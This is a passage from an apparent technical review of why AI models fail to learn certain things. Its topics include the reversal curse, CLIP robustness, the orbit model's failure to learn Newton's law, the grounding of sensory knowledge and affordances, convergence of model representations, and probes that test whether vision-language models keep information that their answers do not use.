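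Researchers disagree about whether the training objective has to change. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the failure in ordinary left-to-right models by changing only the training data. If other teams can repeat this, the usual objective makes reversal harder but doesn't prevent it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that found reversal failures even in models that read in both directions. The proposed reasons include names split into several pieces and data that favour one direction.

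In the most direct recent test of added data, *Distilling Directional Verification* (October 2026), Seo and Lim trained small "student" models on facts about parents and children. When the training data had no answers naming a parent's child, the students scored below 3% on questions asking for the child, even when they were trained to fill in words in any order. This seems to conflict with the successes of fill-in-the-blank training. One possible explanation is that Coda-Forno and colleagues showed their models most other facts in both directions, while these students had no such examples.

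Seo and Lim used larger models as teachers to supply the missing answers. The teachers often couldn't name a child when given the parent, but they could assess a suggested child. For each candidate, the researchers measured how probable the parent's name was after the words "[child]'s parent is", and chose the candidate with the highest score. These labels were right 90.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% when the teachers scored candidates in the parent-to-child direction, with a correction for how common each name was.

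Students trained on the better labels answered 78.0% of questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for students trained on the others. After the researchers allowed for small spelling differences, nearly all of the students' answers matched the labels they had received. This supports the training explanation well, because changing the accuracy of the labels changed the students' accuracy by almost the same amount. But the main test reused the training questions, so it shows that the students learned those answers, not that they learned to reverse new facts.

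The repairs described by Coda-Forno and colleagues may be narrow in a similar way. The models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the models had learned two separate facts. A simple classifier also detected no consistent change that turned one into the other, though a more complicated relationship could exist.

### Restyled photographs and CLIP

The 2018 study of texture and shape described earlier included an early retraining experiment in vision. Geirhos and colleagues restyled ImageNet photographs to look like paintings, which kept the shapes of objects but made their original textures useless for recognising them. A network trained on these pictures relied much more on shape than one with the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to make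 it do so.

The retraining may have fixed less than it first seemed to, because later evidence suggests that many networks rely on small pieces of outline. A network can classify images by shape rather than texture more often without recognising whole shapes as people do.

CLIP handled new kinds of pictures unusually well, such as photographs from sources unlike those usually used to test it. It differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its objective and its use of captions instead of category labels, so any of these could have been responsible. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these factors by comparing models trained on ImageNet pictures, with and without captions, and on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

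For this failure, the mix of training images seems to have mattered more than adding language. Changing the images made a substantial difference to how well the models coped, while the size of the training set, the captions and CLIP's matching objective made little or no difference. Captions still helped indirectly, because they make it easier to assemble a large and varied collection of images.

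The conclusion is less secure for the strongest models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the earlier experiments used models with low accuracy and says the cause of CLIP's robustness is still an open question. The experiments are evidence that the choice of pictures can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that captions never matter.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

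Adding examples may not help if a model can predict them without learning the rule behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each example listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

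The simulations all followed Newton's law of gravity:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

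They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

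The orbit test has a weakness as evidence that a network can fail despite ample data. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which is needed to calculate the force. A network could therefore predict orbits perfectly without being able to work out the size of the force. This doesn't easily explain why some of the formulas leave out distance, though, since the network received the positions.

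### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others from a few examples. The probe checks whether a model's conclusions depend on the true state of the world behind its data.

In one test, something moves along a line of up to five positions, and the model sees only the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" end in the same place, so they represent the same state. The experimenter gives each position a random label of 0 or 1, then fine-tunes the model on a few sequences and their labels. If the model has learned to keep track of position, it should extend the labels correctly to new sequences. The experimenter repeats this with many random sets of labels and calculates two scores:

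R = E[same answer | same state]

D = 1 − E[same answer | different states]

E means the average over pairs of sequences and sets of labels. R is high if the model treats two sequences the same way when they end in the same place, and D is high if it distinguishes those that end in different places. A model needs to score high on both, because it could get a perfect R by giving the same answer to everything. The researchers report both scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

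With five positions, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after the same kind of pretraining. All the models had learned to predict legal moves perfectly. This difference between architectures is a problem for the strong version of the training explanation, which would not predict it from the data.

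The results were worse for Othello, a board game in which the list of moves determines the position of every piece. The researchers pretrained models on 20 million games, and about 90% or more of each model's top predictions were legal moves. Yet pretraining barely changed the transformer's R score (0.70, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network) and lowered its D score from 0.84 to 0.62.

The models seemed to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the whole board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing where every piece is, just as saying how many legs an ordinary dog has doesn't require counting them. Training on more games of the same kind would probably do little to correct this, but training on a task that depends on the whole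 board, such as counting each player's pieces, might do more.

This kind of failure still comes from training if the training objective helps explain it, though it doesn't come from a shortage of relevant examples. The comparison with LSTMs suggests that the architecture also affects which shortcut a model learns.

### Do these results apply to frontier systems?

None of these experiments retrained a frontier model, so their results may not apply to one. The experiment with held-out objects is the least realistic, because a model trained on billions of captioned pictures has almost certainly seen many zebras, and some newer systems learn from text and images together from the start. The experiment is more relevant to rare objects and specialist images, though even for those a few examples could make a large difference.

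The reversal curse has better support outside small experiments. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning because repeating pretraining would have cost too much, but they cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models trained from scratch. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model could also answer direct and reverse questions about it in different words.

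GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, the leading models still couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, so some form of the failure persisted in much larger models. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, with especially large gains on reverse questions.

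Unlike the fine-tuned GPT-3, the frontier models were no worse at recognising the answer to a reverse question in a multiple-choice test than the answer to a forward one. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the information but fail to recall it. But a model could also answer a reverse question by checking each option in the direction it knows, as the teachers did in the parent-and-child experiment, so recognising the answer doesn't prove that it has learned the reversed fact. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model suggest an answer and then check it.

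Whether more data helps in a synthetic experiment can also depend on the ability tested and the amount of data used. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of invented families in the training text from 2,000 to 200,000, accuracy on unstated facts about the families used for testing fell from above 95% to below 5%. Over the same range, the models became much better at applying the family relations to new people described in the prompt.

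Variety mattered as well as quantity. With 10,000 families, accuracy on inverse relations between new people rose from 13.5% when each family appeared in one version of the text to 95% when it appeared in ten. Real text is far more varied than the few sentence patterns in these experiments, so a model trained on it might learn a rule from fewer statements of each fact.

The orbit model is even less like a frontier language model, which has read many explanations of Newton's law and can write down the formula. Its failure shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but leaves open whether larger systems can learn it. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the question was whether models had so far progressed from making predictions to learning such laws, rather than whether they could.

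A better test of whether the results carry over to frontier models would remove the same data at several model sizes and check whether the effect shrinks as models grow. The two sizes in the held-out objects experiment can't establish a trend, because the larger model also had a different encoder, language model and training set. If the effect shrank steadily while everything else stayed the same, researchers would have some basis for estimating how a frontier model would respond. They would still need to check that the filter worked equally well at every size, since a larger model can learn more from the examples the filter misses.

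## Comparing models that lack a sense with people

Language models have no bodies, so comparing them with people can also test whether missing input causes blind spots. If some knowledge depends on touch or movement, models trained only on text and pictures should do badly on questions that require it. The comparison is less controlled than retraining, because people and models differ in far more than their senses, but it covers kinds of input that would be very hard to add to a training set.

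Researchers disagree about how much models that lack a sense can learn. According to the distributional hypothesis, the patterns in which words and images occur together contain most of what people know about the world. People constantly describe what they see, hear and do, so a model with enough data could recover that knowledge without having the experiences. Theories of embodied or grounded cognition hold instead that knowledge depends on the body, so understanding the word "chair" involves partly re-running past experiences of seeing chairs and sitting on them. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* summarises the usual evidence for these theories, such as the finding that language about actions activates the brain's motor cortex. It also gives the main objection, that this activity may accompany understanding without contributing to it.

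### What models learn about the senses from text

The best evidence for the distributional hypothesis comes from Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes were, and compared the answers with people's ratings or with how often people confused the two. The models received only text, so a colour appeared as a hex code such as #FF0000 (bright red). Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

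| | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people didn't agree closely either. When the researchers split their participants into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The consonant and pitch ratings were also new, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

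Some of the high correlations may come from how the researchers described the stimuli. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so a model can judge similarity partly by comparing numbers. Pitch and loudness also have numerical scales. The correlations were much lower for taste and timbre, where the stimuli had names such as "quinine" and "oboe" that contain no measurements. But comparing numbers can't explain why the models rated two notes exactly an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do, although many other pairs of notes are closer in frequency. The models could have learned this from writing about music, as the distributional hypothesis predicts.

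GPT-4 was also trained on images. If the images helped, its advantage over the other two models should be largest for colour. Its correlation with people's ratings was higher than the other two models' average by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. Better training on text is therefore a more likely explanation than the images.

Models do worse on the parts of a word's meaning that relate to the senses and the body. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large collections of people's ratings of words. The models agreed closely with people on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, but less closely on sensory and motor ones. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which appears to be an early version of the same study, concluded that models can learn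 about emotion from language alone but acquire only "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge".

The 2023 version also suggested that visual training had brought GPT-4 closer to people, which seems to conflict with Marjieh and colleagues' finding on colour. GPT-4 differed from earlier models in many ways besides its training on images, and only Marjieh and colleagues compared its gain on a visual task with its gains on tasks where images shouldn't help. Still, the two tests measure different things, and a model might predict how similar two colours look to people but not how much people rely on sight, touch or their hands when they think about a hammer.

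### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth are comparable to models without vision, because they can learn about colour only from what others tell them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about the causes and effects of an object's colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their knowledge of objects and events strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for things sighted people usually learn by looking.

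Blind and sighted people still differ in some ways, though. In a study by Kim and colleagues, described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. A test of colour naming alone would have missed this difference. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour serves no purpose.

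These findings count against the claim that someone must see colours to know much about them. They don't show that text alone is enough, because blind people can still touch, hear and move around, and can ask questions when they are unsure. A language model has none of these other senses.

### A test on 40 photographs

Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, looked for knowledge that models might fail to learn from pictures and text. They compared 18 VLMs with 2,043 people on 40 photographs of everyday places. The photographs came from an unpublished collection, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

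The researchers set 15 tasks in five groups. General knowledge tasks included naming the objects in a scene. Sensory tasks included judging how loud or warm the place would be, and emotional tasks included judging how safe it would feel. Prediction tasks included describing what might change in the next five minutes. The fifth group covered affordances, the actions a place makes possible for someone in it. For these tasks, people and models listed things one might do there, explained to a blind person how to walk through the scene, and described where they might sit to rest.

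Most of these questions have no single right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far the models' descriptions were from people's. They used three existing models to turn each description into a vector, and calculated the cosine distance between vectors, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. They then adjusted this distance for how much people differ from one another:

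HCD = (d − LB) / (UB − LB)

HCD stands for human-calibrated cosine distance, and d is the median distance between the models' and people's descriptions of a photograph. The lower bound, LB, is the typical distance between one person's description and the average of the other people's descriptions of the same photograph. The upper bound, UB, is close to the largest distance between people's descriptions of one photograph and the average descriptions of other photographs.

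Suppose LB is 0.30, UB is 0.80 and d is 0.40. The score is then (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, so the model's descriptions are a fifth of the way from an ordinary human description to a description of the wrong photograph. A score of 0 means the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to each other. A negative score means they are closer to the human average than a typical person's, and a score above 1 means they are further from it than a description of a different scene.

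The models did worst on affordances, scoring about 0.18 higher than the average of the other four groups, where higher is worse. When they received the same instructions as people, they did almost as badly on the sensory tasks. The researchers then tried two other sets of instructions, one they had developed with GPT-4o-mini to produce more humanlike answers and one that each model had written for itself. The first set lowered the score by 0.27 on sensory tasks, 0.23 on emotional tasks and 0.18 on prediction. Neither set made a detectable difference on affordances. This suggests that the sensory deficit arose largely because the original instructions didn't bring out what the models could do, while the affordance deficit had some other cause or needed a different kind of prompt.

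Newer models did better on sensory and emotional tasks, but Rosenberg and colleagues found no reliable improvement on affordances. Models may still be improving slowly on affordances, because the estimated improvement was about half that on sensory and emotional tasks and its confidence interval only just included zero. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

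### Six explanations for the affordance deficit

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six possible reasons for the deficit. The first was prompt length, since some of the models can process only a short text and a long prompt would leave less room for the answer. They ruled this out because the prompts for affordance tasks weren't longer than the others.

Next, they checked whether the models were less certain about affordances by counting uses of 32 hedging words, such as "maybe" and "possibly". The models hedged more than people overall, but no more on affordances than on other tasks.

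A third possibility was that the models knew only stereotyped facts about what people do in each kind of place. The researchers reasoned that stereotyped answers would cluster around the human average and produce negative scores. Only 13.8% of the affordance scores were negative, about the same as for general knowledge and far fewer than for the sensory, emotional and prediction tasks. But this test can miss shallow knowledge, because a model that gave the same unhumanlike answer to every question would get a high score.

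To find out whether the vision encoder was losing spatial information, one of the researchers wrote a description of each scene that said where things were and how far away. The description of a church, for example, placed chairs immediately in front of the viewer and the altar about 25 metres ahead, up two shallow steps. Six models, the newest from each company or family, then did the walking and sitting tasks from these descriptions instead of the photographs. If the encoder had been the main problem, their scores should have improved, but the average rose only from 0.16 to 0.22. The whole increase came from the sitting task, and walking scores hardly changed.

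The descriptions might have left out something important, so the researchers gave them to 800 people who hadn't seen the photographs. These people's answers scored 0.11 on average, with 0.04 for sitting and 0.18 for walking. The text therefore contained nearly everything a person needs to choose a seat, but was a poorer substitute for the photograph when planning a route. The sitting result is good evidence that the encoder isn't the only problem, because the models did badly even with text that was enough for people.

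The fifth explanation was that the models don't place themselves in the scene. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model it was standing where the camera was, facing into the scene. This helped, mainly on the sitting task, and reduced the number of scores above 1. The overall effect was tiny, at 0.007 on a scale where 1 is a different photograph. Since only the prompt had changed and not the weights, at least a little of the deficit on sitting was a failure of elicitation.

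Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether affordances are scarce in training data, since reporting bias may mean that people rarely write that a chair is for sitting on. They searched the captions in two collections of 12 million images each for 40 words related to affordances and 40 emotional words that are equally common in ordinary English. The emotional words made up 52% of the matches in one collection and 56% in the other, so affordance words were only slightly scarcer.

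The bigger difference was in how the captions used the words. Captions often mention a "path through the forest", but they almost never describe where "you" can walk. In both caption collections, the share of matches that appeared in sentences containing "you" or "your" was more than 90 percentage points lower than in WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. The other grammatical differences were small, and phrases about spatial relations were more common in the captions.

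Rosenberg and colleagues don't think that scarce data alone explains the deficit. They found only a correlation between captions and performance, and most of the differences were modest. Another problem is that a VLM contains a language model, which was probably trained on a great many instructions addressed to "you". The VLM's training may instead lack such instructions paired with pictures of the places they describe. In the experiment with held-out objects, a missing link of this kind was enough to cause failures even though both halves of the model had learned the object. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing their version of the idea by fine-tuning a VLM on descriptions that address someone who is about to act.

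The researchers favor an explanation that combines the scarcity of language about affordances with the models' lack of a body. They argue that understanding what a place allows may require three-dimensional experience that photographs and captions can't supply. Their experiments are consistent with this, but none gave a model such experience, so they can't show that it would help.

### Does distance from people's wording measure understanding?

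A model's description can differ from people's and still be right. The models wrote 56 words on average, while people, who received 25 cents per description, wrote 14. Suppose a person names one comfortable bench and a model lists the bench, a low wall and two chairs. The model has answered the question at least as well, but the extra seats move its description's vector away from that of the person's description.

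Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether style could explain the affordance deficit. The models' affordance descriptions weren't unusually long, repetitive or cheerful compared with their descriptions for other tasks, so a general difference in style can't be the whole explanation. But the same style might matter more for some questions. For example, wordiness may do little harm when everyone describes the same objects, but more when people mention only one of many possible seats or routes.

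The score may also miss important errors. "Turn left at the altar" and "turn right at the altar" share nearly all their words, so their vectors may be close, even though the wrong one could lead a blind person into a wall. One of the three models that produced the vectors was CLIP, and a version of CLIP ignored the word "not" in the captioning tests described earlier.

The answers from the 800 people who read the spatial descriptions make the score harder to interpret. They were closer to the answers of people who had seen the photographs (0.11) than the six models' answers were, even with the photographs (0.16). Either the text gave people almost everything they needed, or answers score better partly for being written the way people write, or both.

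A more direct test would check the answers themselves. For the sitting task, judges could mark whether each surface a model suggests is in the photograph and would support a person. For the walking task, volunteers could follow the instructions in a virtual copy of the scene, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. If models still did much worse than people, the case for a gap in understanding would be far stronger. Until then, the study shows that models describe affordances differently from people, but only suggests that they understand them less well.

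### Will models with different senses converge?

Some researchers expect the choice of senses to matter less as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same internal picture of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, text and images are like shadows cast by the same world, so a good enough model of either should end up representing that world.

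Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Training on more tasks narrows the range of possible representations, because fewer of them work well for all the tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, in which each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one piece of text. Consider a model that learns by telling apart events that occur close together and events chosen at random. If it learns perfectly, its vectors satisfy

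f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

Here f(a) and f(b) are the vectors for two events, and c is a constant. PMI, introduced earlier, measures how often two things occur together compared with chance. It depends only on the events, not on whether a model is trained on images or text of them, so an image model and a text model should learn the same pattern of similarities.

The proof no longer applies when one kind of data leaves out information that the other contains. If a four-legged dog and a five-legged dog are both captioned "a dog", a text model can't tell them apart. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

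To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. If two of the ten match, the score is 0.2. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the models.

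Three teams re-examined this evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) pointed out that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider models have longer vectors, which can look similar by chance, and deeper models have more layers, which give researchers more chances to find a good match. The team estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then adjusted the real scores for it. After the adjustment, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore think that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.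 They describe this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious problem in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be any other car, so two models can agree without sharing much detail. When the researchers searched 15 million pictures instead, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well in the larger collections, so the fall wasn't just a side effect of having more pictures.

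The agreement between text and images was stable only when Koepke and colleagues widened the search to the nearest 1% of the collection. This suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. A five-legged dog differs from an ordinary one in this kind of detail. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

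When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disputes this part of the criticism. With detailed, human-written captions, better language models did align more closely with a vision model. The correlation between ability and alignment was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. But they also used 1,024 pictures at a time, which leaves the problem of fine detail unresolved. Even with good captions, the alignment score was a little above 0.3 for a vision model and a language model, and about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

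It is also unclear whether the remaining gap comes from the data. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch described earlier to the data, but *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) puts more weight on the training objective. It reports that a text model with 109 million weights, trained to predict vectors instead of the next word, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times larger. If other teams can repeat this result, next-word prediction is part of the reason language models align poorly with vision.

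Similar vectors may matter less for behaviour than this debate implies. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models gave similar answers despite different internal representations, so a lack of convergence doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Convergence also wouldn't let a model use a new sense immediately. In 1688, the philosopher William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Huh and colleagues expect that such a person would need some visual experience first but would then learn quickly, as children who gained sight did in a study they cite. If affordances work in the same way, a model that already knows about chairs from text and pictures might need only a little experience of moving around to learn where it could sit.

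## Looking inside models for missing or unused information

When a VLM says that a five-legged dog has four legs, its vision encoder may have lost the information about the fifth leg, or the encoder's vectors may contain it and the language model answered "four" anyway. Tests of a model's answers can't easily separate these cases, because in both the wrong answers tend to be the usual number. The developer needs to know which it is, because missing information requires a change to the encoder or its training data. If the information is present but unused, a better encoder won't help much, and the developer should train the language model to use what it receives or find a better prompt.

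### How a probe works

The usual tool for telling the two apart is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an encoder's vectors contain the number of legs on a dog. They run 400 pictures through the encoder, half with four legs and half with five, and save the vector for each picture. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same throughout. They train the probe on 300 of the vectors, with the right answers as labels, and test it on the other 100. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, calculates

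p(five legs) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · v + b))

Here v is the picture's vector, and w and b are the numbers that the probe learns. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example has two. If training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, a picture with the vector (1.0, 0.3) has a total of 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2. The probability of "five" is then 0.77, so the probe classifies the picture as "five". A picture with the vector (0.2, 0.9) has a total of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe classifies it as "four".

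Suppose the probe gets 90 of the 100 test pictures right and the whole VLM gets 50. The encoder may have kept the leg count and the language model ignored it, but the probe may also have learned the task itself from its 300 worked examples. One control is to give each breed of dog an arbitrary label and train an identical probe to predict those labels. If that probe does just as well, this kind of probe can learn almost any rule, and its success with legs is weaker evidence that the encoder kept the count. Another control is to train the probe on vectors from an encoder with random weights. If it still gets 85% right, the encoder's training contributed little to the probe's score.

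If someone edited a fifth leg into half of the photographs, the probe might detect traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. The experimenter should edit the four-legged dogs too, for example by redrawing one leg.

A probe that passes these controls shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* does this with directions in the vectors that correspond to concepts such as colours. The researchers could make a model treat a red flower as blue by pushing the vectors along one of these directions.

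A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because the model's internal vectors may encode it nonlinearly.

### Left and right in CLIP

CLIP often can't tell "the dog is left of the cat" from "the cat is left of the dog". In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether CLIP's encoder loses the direction or keeps it but the matching score fails to reveal it. They use "readout" to mean any rule that turns a model's vectors into an answer, so a probe is a readout with learned weights. The readout they used has no learned weights, so it can't have learned the task itself.

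They first proved that some readouts can't work. If a score depends only on which words a caption contains, the two captions above must get the same score. Adding the distance between the animals doesn't help, because that distance stays the same when the animals swap places. Better vectors don't help either. The score needs a quantity that changes sign when the animals swap.

Li and colleagues obtained one from the vectors for individual patches, the small squares into which the encoder divides a picture. For each noun in the caption, their readout finds the patches that match it best and averages their positions to get a centre, c. It then calculates

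D = e · (c₁ − c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the centres of the first and second objects, and e is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the caption names. If the dog's centre is (0.3, 0.5), the cat's is (0.7, 0.5) and "left" is (−1, 0), then "the dog is left of the cat" scores −1 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.4. The reversed caption scores −0.4, so the readout picks "the dog is left of the cat".

The researchers tried this on nine families of models and five sets of questions. These are the results for CLIP and for SigLIP2, a newer encoder from Google:

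| Question set | Guessing | CLIP's own score | New readout on CLIP | SigLIP2's own score | New readout on SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG-Relation, left/right | 50% | 49.6% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| COCO-spatial | 50% | 45.3% | 92.3% | 49.0% | 96.5% |
| What'sUp-A | 25% | 27.0% | 31.6% | 29.2% | 74.3% |
| What'sUp-B | 50% | 53.7% | 93.2% | 51.7% | 100% |
| VSR, horizontal | 50% | 53.9% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 76.1% |

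As a control, Li and colleagues paired every caption with an unrelated picture. A method that uses the picture should then score at chance, and the new readout did, scoring 49.0% for CLIP on the left/right questions. The control matters because some benchmarks are easy to answer without the picture. On another benchmark, where the wrong caption swaps who did what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3% with the right pictures and 88.5% with unrelated ones.

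A negative result can depend heavily on the readout. On What'sUp-A, the standard version of the new readout barely helped eight of the nine families. But a variant that locates each word separately raised one of those eight, DFN5B, from 27% to 63% using the same frozen vectors. Someone who had tried only the standard version might have concluded that the information was missing.

The results support a narrower claim than the title suggests. The proofs don't cover CLIP's actual score, which compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole caption. That score does change with word order, but not in a useful way. The whole-picture vector may have lost the direction, even though the patches together retain it. The readout also takes each patch's position from the grid, so its success shows only that the patch vectors still identify which object is where, not that anything in the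 encoder represents "left of".

This still complicates Kamath and colleagues' explanation that spatial reasoning is weak because captions rarely mention position. A version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, the caption collection they searched, went from 49% to 89% on left and right with the new readout. The encoder kept the objects' locations despite the shortage of spatial captions, though that shortage may have kept the matching score from reflecting them. Extra training aimed at this kind of weakness didn't fix the matching score. Three versions of CLIP fine-tuned to handle caption structure better got between 49% and 51%.

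A language model attached to the encoder can be a much better readout. Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM from 2026, got 90% of the left/right questions right when it answered in chat, but 75% when it was scored by the probabilities it gave to each candidate answer. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, got about 66% with both methods.

### Between the encoder and the answer

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) traces visual information through a VLM. The researchers connected each of four encoders to the language model Vicuna, then gave each encoder and the VLM built on it the same six tasks. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four points labelled A to D. The VLM had to name the letter of the corresponding point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four labelled points and took the closest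 match. They also tested each VLM with a blank image.

The results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without any text, were:

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part on two objects of one kind | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
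| Which object is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The VLM did little better with the picture than without it, and its preferences for particular letters were much the same either way. DINOv2 by itself beat the other encoders on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it led on none.

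Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurred. The encoder's method still worked on the vectors inside the adapter and most layers of the language model, so most of the information was still there. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task, and it increased the model's attention to the marked points.

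The comparison was somewhat unfair to the VLMs. The researchers gave the encoder's method the exact locations of the marked points, whereas the VLM had to find the points and read their labels. For the depth task, they also trained an extra component on separate pictures with known depths. Some of the gap comes from this extra help rather than from information that the VLM ignored.

Training can also cause a model to leave information unused. In these VLMs, only the adapter was trained on pictures. The language model stayed frozen, so it couldn't learn to use visual detail. This can't be the whole explanation, because three widely used VLMs whose parts were trained together showed the same kind of drop. But fine-tuning the language model helped, as we would expect if its lack of training on pictures was part of the problem.

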